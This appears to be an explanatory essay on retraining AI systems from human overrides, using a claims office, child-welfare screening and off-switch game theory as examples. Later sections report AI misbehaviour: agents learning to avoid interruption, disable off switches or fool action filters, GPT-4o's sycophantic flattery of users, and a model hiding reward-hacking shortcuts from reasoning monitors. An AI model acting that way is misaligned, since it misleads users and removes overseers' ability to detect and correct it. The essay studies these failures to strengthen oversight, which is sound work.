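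4. They trained the final model on the screeners' decision in the cases that remained, and on the recorded outcome everywhere else.

This also helps with selective labels, because when the screeners consistently decline a certain kind of call, their agreement can stand in for the missing outcome.

The researchers tested the method on 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. The quarter of investigated cases that the new model ranked as riskiest included more families who went on to receive services, and more cases where the investigator upheld the caller's concerns, than the other model's riskiest quarter. The two models were about equally good at predicting which children would end up in care.

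The method is vulnerable to errors that all the experts share. The researchers simulated such errors using hospital records and invented experts, and measured how often a model ranked a patient who needed priority above one who did not. A model trained only on outcomes did so 79.5 per cent of the time. When every expert turned away 80 per cent of the women who needed priority, the new method still scored 80.7 per cent, because the experts' decisions were not uniform enough to count as agreement. When every expert turned away all women, it scored 60.2 per cent. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the method changes how often a model selects people from different groups, but such a change can also mean the model has improved.

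In the heart-failure example, 70 per cent of clinicians override the recommendation. This is well below 95 per cent, so the method would use the patients' outcomes instead of the clinicians' choices. But if 48 of the 50 clinicians lacked the skill, the method would wrongly treat their referrals as expert agreement and learn from them.

The hotline calls also date from before the county had a model, so the screeners made their decisions without seeing a recommendation. Reviewers who have seen one may agree with each other only because they all followed it. In the claims office, reviewers accept about 97 per cent of the system's decisions, so most of its output would look like expert agreement. The office should apply this method only to claims that reviewers decided without seeing the system's answer.

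### Asking for reasons and testing the result

Reasons help developers sort overrides, but giving them takes reviewers time. Singh and colleagues think that even ten seconds of form-filling is too much for a clinician who handles dozens of recommendations an hour, and recommend one or two clicks. In the claims office, ten seconds for each of 344 overrides adds up to about an hour a day across the staff. Spending two minutes on a written explanation for each would take more than 11 hours, enough time to check 138 more files.

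The effort of overriding also changes which overrides reach the developers. In the earlier formula for Ruth's decision, raising the effort of an override from 0 to 1 raises her threshold for overriding from 0.33 to 0.40. She then leaves more of the doubtful refusals in place, and they enter the training data as acceptances.

A short list of reason codes is a reasonable compromise: wrong data, something not in the file, disagreement, no time or staff, office rule, and needs a specialist. The office could also ask for a fuller explanation of 20 randomly chosen overrides a day, which would take 40 minutes. Singh and colleagues propose showing supervisors where each clinician lacks skill so that they can offer training. But if managers can see the "needs a specialist" code, reviewers who expect to suffer for admitting a weakness may pick another reason.

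Developers should also check overrides against what happened later. A simple comparison can mislead them, because doctors may override the system more often for sicker patients, who do worse whatever the doctor decides. Singh and colleagues recommend statistical methods that adjust for such differences. The claims office can use its random audits, which cover accepted decisions as well as overrides.

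Before release, the new model needs to be tested on claims that weren't used to train it. Auditors need to check only the claims on which the old and new models disagree, because the rest can't show which model is better. If the models disagree on 200 of 10,000 claims, auditors can check those in about 17 hours. If the new model is right on 125 of them and the old one on 75, the new model makes 50 fewer errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

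Auditors should also count the errors for each type of claim. If the new model makes 60 fewer errors on misread invoices but 10 more on storm damage, the office should find out why before it releases the model.

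## How retraining changes the human check

Suppose the new model passes its tests and the claims office starts using it. It makes fewer errors than the old one, but most of those that remain are of a kind reviewers seldom notice. The same reviewers, working just as well, then catch a smaller share of the model's errors.

### One round of retraining

Of the office's 300 daily errors, suppose that 200 are easy to see and 100 are hard. An easy one might be a refusal for lack of a receipt when the receipt is on the next page. A hard one might rest on a plausible but wrong reading of the policy. Reviewers catch 70 per cent of the easy errors and 10 per cent of the hard ones, or 150 in all. Developers retrain the model on these corrections, and the new version makes 90 per cent fewer easy errors but as many hard ones as before:

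| Each day | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 200 | 20 |
| Hard errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 150 | 24 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 150 | 96 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 20% |
| Mistaken overrides (2% of right decisions) | 194 | 198 |
| Share of overrides that are correct | 44% | 11% |
| Errors at the end of the day | 344 | 294 |

Reviewers miss 96 errors a day instead of 150, so the retraining was worthwhile. They still catch 70 per cent of easy errors and 10 per cent of hard ones, but their overall detection rate fell because hard errors rose from a third of the total to five sixths. A manager who looked only at the overall rate would think that the reviewers had become careless.

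The overrides now do more harm than before. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, review adds a net 174 errors a day, compared with 44 under the old model. The new model makes 180 fewer errors a day than the old one, but the total after review is only 50 lower.

Developers who want to retrain the model again will also find the new overrides less useful. An auditor who spends five minutes on each override used to find a correct one every 11 minutes, and now needs 46. The filter described earlier, which accepted 80 per cent of correct overrides and 30 per cent of mistaken ones, would let through about 19 correct overrides and 59 mistaken ones, so it would no longer produce a net gain.

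Hard errors survive retraining partly because the records show most of them as accepted. Each day's records contain 140 corrections and 60 acceptances of easy errors, so most of that evidence supports the right decision. For hard errors, they contain 10 corrections and 90 acceptances, so a model trained to match the records will tend to keep making those errors.

Reviewers could make this result less severe by making fewer mistaken overrides once they learn that the new model is better. To keep 44 per cent of their overrides correct, they would have to overturn only about 0.3 per cent of correct decisions, and that caution would probably make them miss more errors. Retraining might also remove some hard errors, particularly if audits supply examples that reviewers missed.

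The office could also have reviewers spend longer on fewer files. Suppose the system defers the kinds of claim in which hard errors occur, and reviewers then catch 40 per cent of the hard errors and overturn only 0.5 per cent of correct decisions. They would catch 54 of the 120 errors, and slightly more than half of their overrides would be correct.

### What a falling override rate can mean

In this example the override rate falls from 3.4 to 2.2 per cent because the model improved. The same fall could happen with the old model if reviewers were tired, or if they gave up on doubtful cases because overriding had become too much trouble. With invented figures for those two cases, each row below has 222 overrides a day:

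| Reason for the fall | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors missed | Wrong decisions per 1,000 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model improved | 24 | 198 | 96 | 10 |
| Reviewers are tired | 97 | 125 | 203 | 21 |
| Reviewers gave up on doubtful cases | 120 | 102 | 180 | 18 |

Tired reviewers make fewer overrides of all kinds. Reviewers who have given up still override when they are most certain, so a larger share of their overrides is correct.

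The office can audit a random sample of accepted decisions to find out whether the model improved. In 2,100 files, auditors should find about 21 errors if the model improved and roughly twice as many if it didn't. Distinguishing tired reviewers from discouraged ones is harder, because the office would also have to audit the overrides and ask reviewers which decisions they doubted but let pass.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. Singh and colleagues cite a review of studies in which clinicians overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of computer alerts about medication. Such rates depend on how a clinic earns its money as well as on the quality of the alerts, though people usually treat them as proof that the alerts are bad. If a clinic charges for each service, referring a heart patient to a specialist can be more profitable than prescribing the recommended drug, so a doctor may override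 sound advice. The same doctor might accept the advice if the clinic were paid for improving patients' health.

### What the records leave out

Retraining can also hide errors from the people meant to find them. This starts when developers count passive acceptance, where a reviewer leaves a decision unchanged, as approval. Singh and colleagues give the example of an early-career clinician who accepts 95 per cent of recommendations. If the claims office trains on such acceptances, the next model becomes more confident about whatever reviewers let through. Fewer of those cases then fall below the deferral threshold, so reviewers see fewer of them. The office can weaken this loop by counting an acceptance only if the reviewer opened the relevant documents.

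*Selective labels* cause a similar problem, because the office rarely learns whether a refusal was wrong. Suppose the model refuses 1,000 claims with handwritten invoices, of which 600 (60 per cent) are valid. A third of the customers with valid claims appeal and win, and 50 of the others appeal and lose. If developers treat every refusal that nobody overturned as correct, only 20 per cent of the claims will be recorded as valid, and the next model will refuse similar claims with more confidence. If developers use only the appeals, 80 per cent will look valid.

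As De-Arteaga and colleagues explain, statistical corrections for missing outcomes fail when people consistently make the decision that hides the outcome for some kind of case. The claims office can solve this problem by fully investigating a random 100 of the 1,000 refusals, which would estimate the share of refused claims that were valid to within about 10 percentage points. A court can't release defendants at random to see what they do, so it has to rely on differences between judges, as the bail study did.

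Retraining can also eliminate a recommendation. In their own clinical work, Singh and colleagues saw some recommendations gradually disappear because the clinicians who overrode them lacked the skill to carry them out. Once the system stops recommending a drug, clinicians can't accept or reject the advice, so no new evidence builds up that would bring it back. If the clinicians learned to prescribe the drug the following year, the system would not detect the change. In the claims office, reviewers might override every suggestion to send a surveyor because none is free. If the model learns to stop making that suggestion, hiring more surveyors won't restore it. Developers can prevent this by continuing to show a small random share of the dropped recommendations, preferably to people who have the skill to judge them.

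Approval rules remove another kind of evidence. In the earlier example, Ruth's threshold for overriding rose from 0.33 to 0.60 when she needed a supervisor's signature. Suppose she sees 100 refusals and correctly judges that each is 45 per cent likely to be wrong. Without the rule she overrides all of them, and an audit could sort the 45 good overrides from the 55 bad ones. With the rule she overrides none, and the records contain 100 acceptances, 45 of them wrong. The model therefore gets corrections mainly for its most obvious mistakes and few for close calls, where they would be most useful. A "not sure" button would recover some of this information if pressing it took one click and affected neither the claim nor how managers rate her.

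Even careful reviewers may gradually change what they look for. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that a tool built to predict one narrow outcome can shift the criteria people use. If Allegheny's screeners came to care only about placements, the outcome the county's model predicts, they might stop sending help to other families who need it. Their decisions would then agree with the model more often, and developers could mistake this for evidence that the model had improved.

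### When a machine has reason to accept an override

Unlike a model that scores claims, an AI agent that can plan might be able to avoid its reviewers, so it matters whether its training gives it a reason to accept being stopped.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this with a game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to allow it. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but only she knows how good the action is.

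Suppose an agent in the claims office is about to make a payment. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the payment is worth 10 units to the office and a 20 per cent chance that it does 20 units of harm. Paying at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4, on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent waits for a reviewer who always decides correctly, the payment goes through only if it is beneficial, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, on average.

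In general, let *p* be the chance that the action is good, *G* the benefit if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Waiting for a perfect reviewer then beats the agent's next best option by the smaller of *pG* and (1 − *p*)*H*. That amount is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent is unsure whether the action is good. The agent has a reason to leave the off switch alone because it can learn from the reviewer's decision whether the action is good.

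Human error weakens this result. If the reviewer makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, and acting at once would be better than doing nothing, waiting is better than acting only when

*e* < (1 − *p*)*H* / (*pG* + (1 − *p*)*H*).

With the figures above, the agent should wait for the reviewer if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the agent is 95 per cent sure that the payment is good, it should wait only if she is wrong less than 9.5 per cent of the time, and if it is 99 per cent sure, less than 2 per cent. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect reviewer.

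Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. The chance that the human allows an action of value *U* is 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)). This is the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula for preferences, except that here a larger *β* means a less reliable person. If the robot's estimate of *U* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting is

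*σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *C*.

*S* measures how steeply the human's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and *C* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on the action's value. The second term is what it would lose if she pressed the switch at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car should not give the toddler an off switch.

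The claims office's reviewers would also fail this test on ordinary decisions. If a right decision scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blocked one 0, waiting for the reviewers loses 44 units over a day before retraining and 174 after it, the same figures as in the earlier comparison of corrections and mistaken overrides. Retraining therefore gives a machine less reason to wait, both because it has less to learn from people and because people catch a smaller share of its errors.

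Making a robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too uncertain accepts oversight but does little useful work, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They recommend that its uncertainty match its real chance of being wrong. Their model assumes that the human is the robot's only source of information about its goal, which they acknowledge is a gap. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself.

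*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports the main result in a version where the robot must estimate the human's preferences from what she communicates. The robot never disables the switch if she is fully rational. Otherwise, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

The result is less secure when each side knows something the other doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an AI assistant that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. Each combination is equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

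| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. This best plan bypasses the user half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals exactly.

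Giving the user more information doesn't always help. Garber and colleagues prove that the best plan can then be for the assistant to ask less often. But if either side can tell the other everything it knows, the better-informed side can safely decide. That is a reason for the claims office to show reviewers the dates and documents the system used. In these models, asking also has no downside, which isn't true in an office with a queue.

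### Interruptions that leave no trace

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, the more important task. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions cut the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5 or less, so the robot may learn to stay inside, which nobody intended.

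Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't bias what it finally learns. It should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it updates its estimates. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa*, two standard methods of reinforcement learning, both keep a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for the long-term value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, which brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, they move that number towards a target:

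- In Q-learning, the target is *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), which uses the best action available in the new situation.
- In Sarsa, the target is *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), which uses the action that the learner actually takes next.

Here *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose *γ* is 0.9, the step earns nothing, and the best next action is worth 10. Half the time, a person interrupts and forces an action worth 0. Q-learning's target is 9 whether or not she interrupts, because the best action was still available. Sarsa's target is 9 without an interruption and 0 with one, for an average of 4.5. If another route is worth 6, Q-learning still ranks the first route higher, but Sarsa switches to the second and so learns to avoid the place where people interrupt it.

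Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses the action its own policy would have chosen, rather than the one forced on it. Q-learning needs interruptions to fail sometimes, because if a person always interrupts at the same point, it can't learn what happens beyond that point. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make the button work with a probability that stays below 1 but rises towards it over time. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but not when the button is there to prevent an injury.

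Many other methods lack this property. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that policy-gradient methods, which developers widely use to train language models, are not safely interruptible without changes. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that a method that only searches for the highest total reward can favour two kinds of evasion. The program may steer towards situations with less oversight, for instance by disabling an off switch in advance, or it may change its behaviour to appear acceptable to the overseer. They cite an experiment in which a program learned to produce inputs that fooled the automatic filter on its actions. Ignoring interventions also has a drawback, because a robot that does so will not learn to avoid damaging itself.

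Safe interruptibility aims to keep a system from learning from interventions, whereas RLIF and the other methods in the previous section learn from them on purpose. Each aim suits a different kind of intervention. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already given the robot the right reward. The person who carries the robot out of the rain isn't correcting its work, so it should learn nothing from her. The system should learn from Ruth when she reverses a refusal because it misjudged the claim, but not when she holds every letter for a day because the printer is broken. A program can't distinguish these cases unless she records a reason.

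Treating overrides as penalties can also push a system towards the errors that people miss. At the detection rates above, 70 per cent of easy errors bring a penalty, compared with 10 per cent of hard ones. A system that replaced one easy error with six hard ones would therefore receive fewer penalties on average. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training favours whatever lowers the penalty.

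### A model that pleased its users

OpenAI had a version of this problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals that score each answer, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The assessment doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed. The company's first explanation,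 quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

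Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. The company chose the favourable figures over their impressions and launched the update. It later wrote that this was "the wrong call". The testers could escalate a doubt but had no override authority.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to block launches based on testers' judgments, even when the metrics look good.

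### A model that stopped mentioning its shortcuts

Google's case concerns a check on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers read this reasoning, often with software, to find out whether the model did the task properly or took a shortcut to its reward, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which estimates the effect of training that acts directly on a model's reasoning. Google examined an existing small training run of this kind. Over the run, mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A person relying on the reasoning could therefore have detected at most 89 per cent of the shortcuts at the start and 64 per cent at the end.

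The model does not seem to have taken fewer shortcuts either, because features typical of shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. If those features are a fair measure, then for every 100 shortcuts it took before, 11 of them undisclosed, it later took 126, about 46 of them undisclosed. The number of undisclosed shortcuts therefore roughly quadrupled.

Google did not use this run for any released model. There is still fairly good evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts, because mentions stayed about the same in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible. Developers who keep the reasoning out of training can still read it and, if they see a shortcut, fix the task that allowed it or check the solution itself.

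### Keeping audits separate from training

In both cases, the developers lost a check by training on it. OpenAI used the same ratings to reward the model and to judge the update, and Google's training affected the text that was supposed to reveal shortcuts. The claims office would make the same mistake if it trained its model on every override and then used the override rate to decide whether the model had improved.

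The office should therefore keep some review data out of training. It could assign each audited file at random, before anyone reads it, either to the developers or to a locked set that they never see. If it audits 420 accepted decisions a day for 20 days and locks away half, it has 4,200 files for testing. With the new model, about 41 of them should contain errors that reviewers missed, enough for the office to notice if the number doubles.

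A locked set becomes less reliable if developers use it too often. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions of the model on the same 2,000 files. If each version averages 24 errors per 2,000 files and the versions' errors are unrelated, the best scorer will make only about 15 errors in this test, by luck alone. The office should choose between versions using one set of files and measure the chosen version's errors on a fresh set.

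The locked files should come from random audits rather than overrides, because overrides contain only errors that somebody noticed. After retraining, 90 of the 96 missed errors are hard. Finding one of those in a random sample takes about nine hours of auditing, compared with less than two hours in the overrides. Developers who need more examples for training may therefore do better with audited overrides. But only a random sample can show how many errors nobody caught, or include kinds of error that reviewers never recognise.

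Finally, the office needs a measure of outcomes that neither the model nor its reviewers can influence. It could have an independent surveyor examine a few refused claims each week and telephone some customers who never appealed. The measure must also match what the office cares about. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe how a US health programme used predicted costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Black patients often cost less than equally sick white patients, so a model could predict costs accurately and still rank healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black patients. More data on costs would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a claims office that judged its model by total payouts could mistake wrong refusals for savings.

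Whoever runs these audits should be able to delay a new version of the model. OpenAI's testers noticed something was off about one update before its launch, and the company released it anyway.
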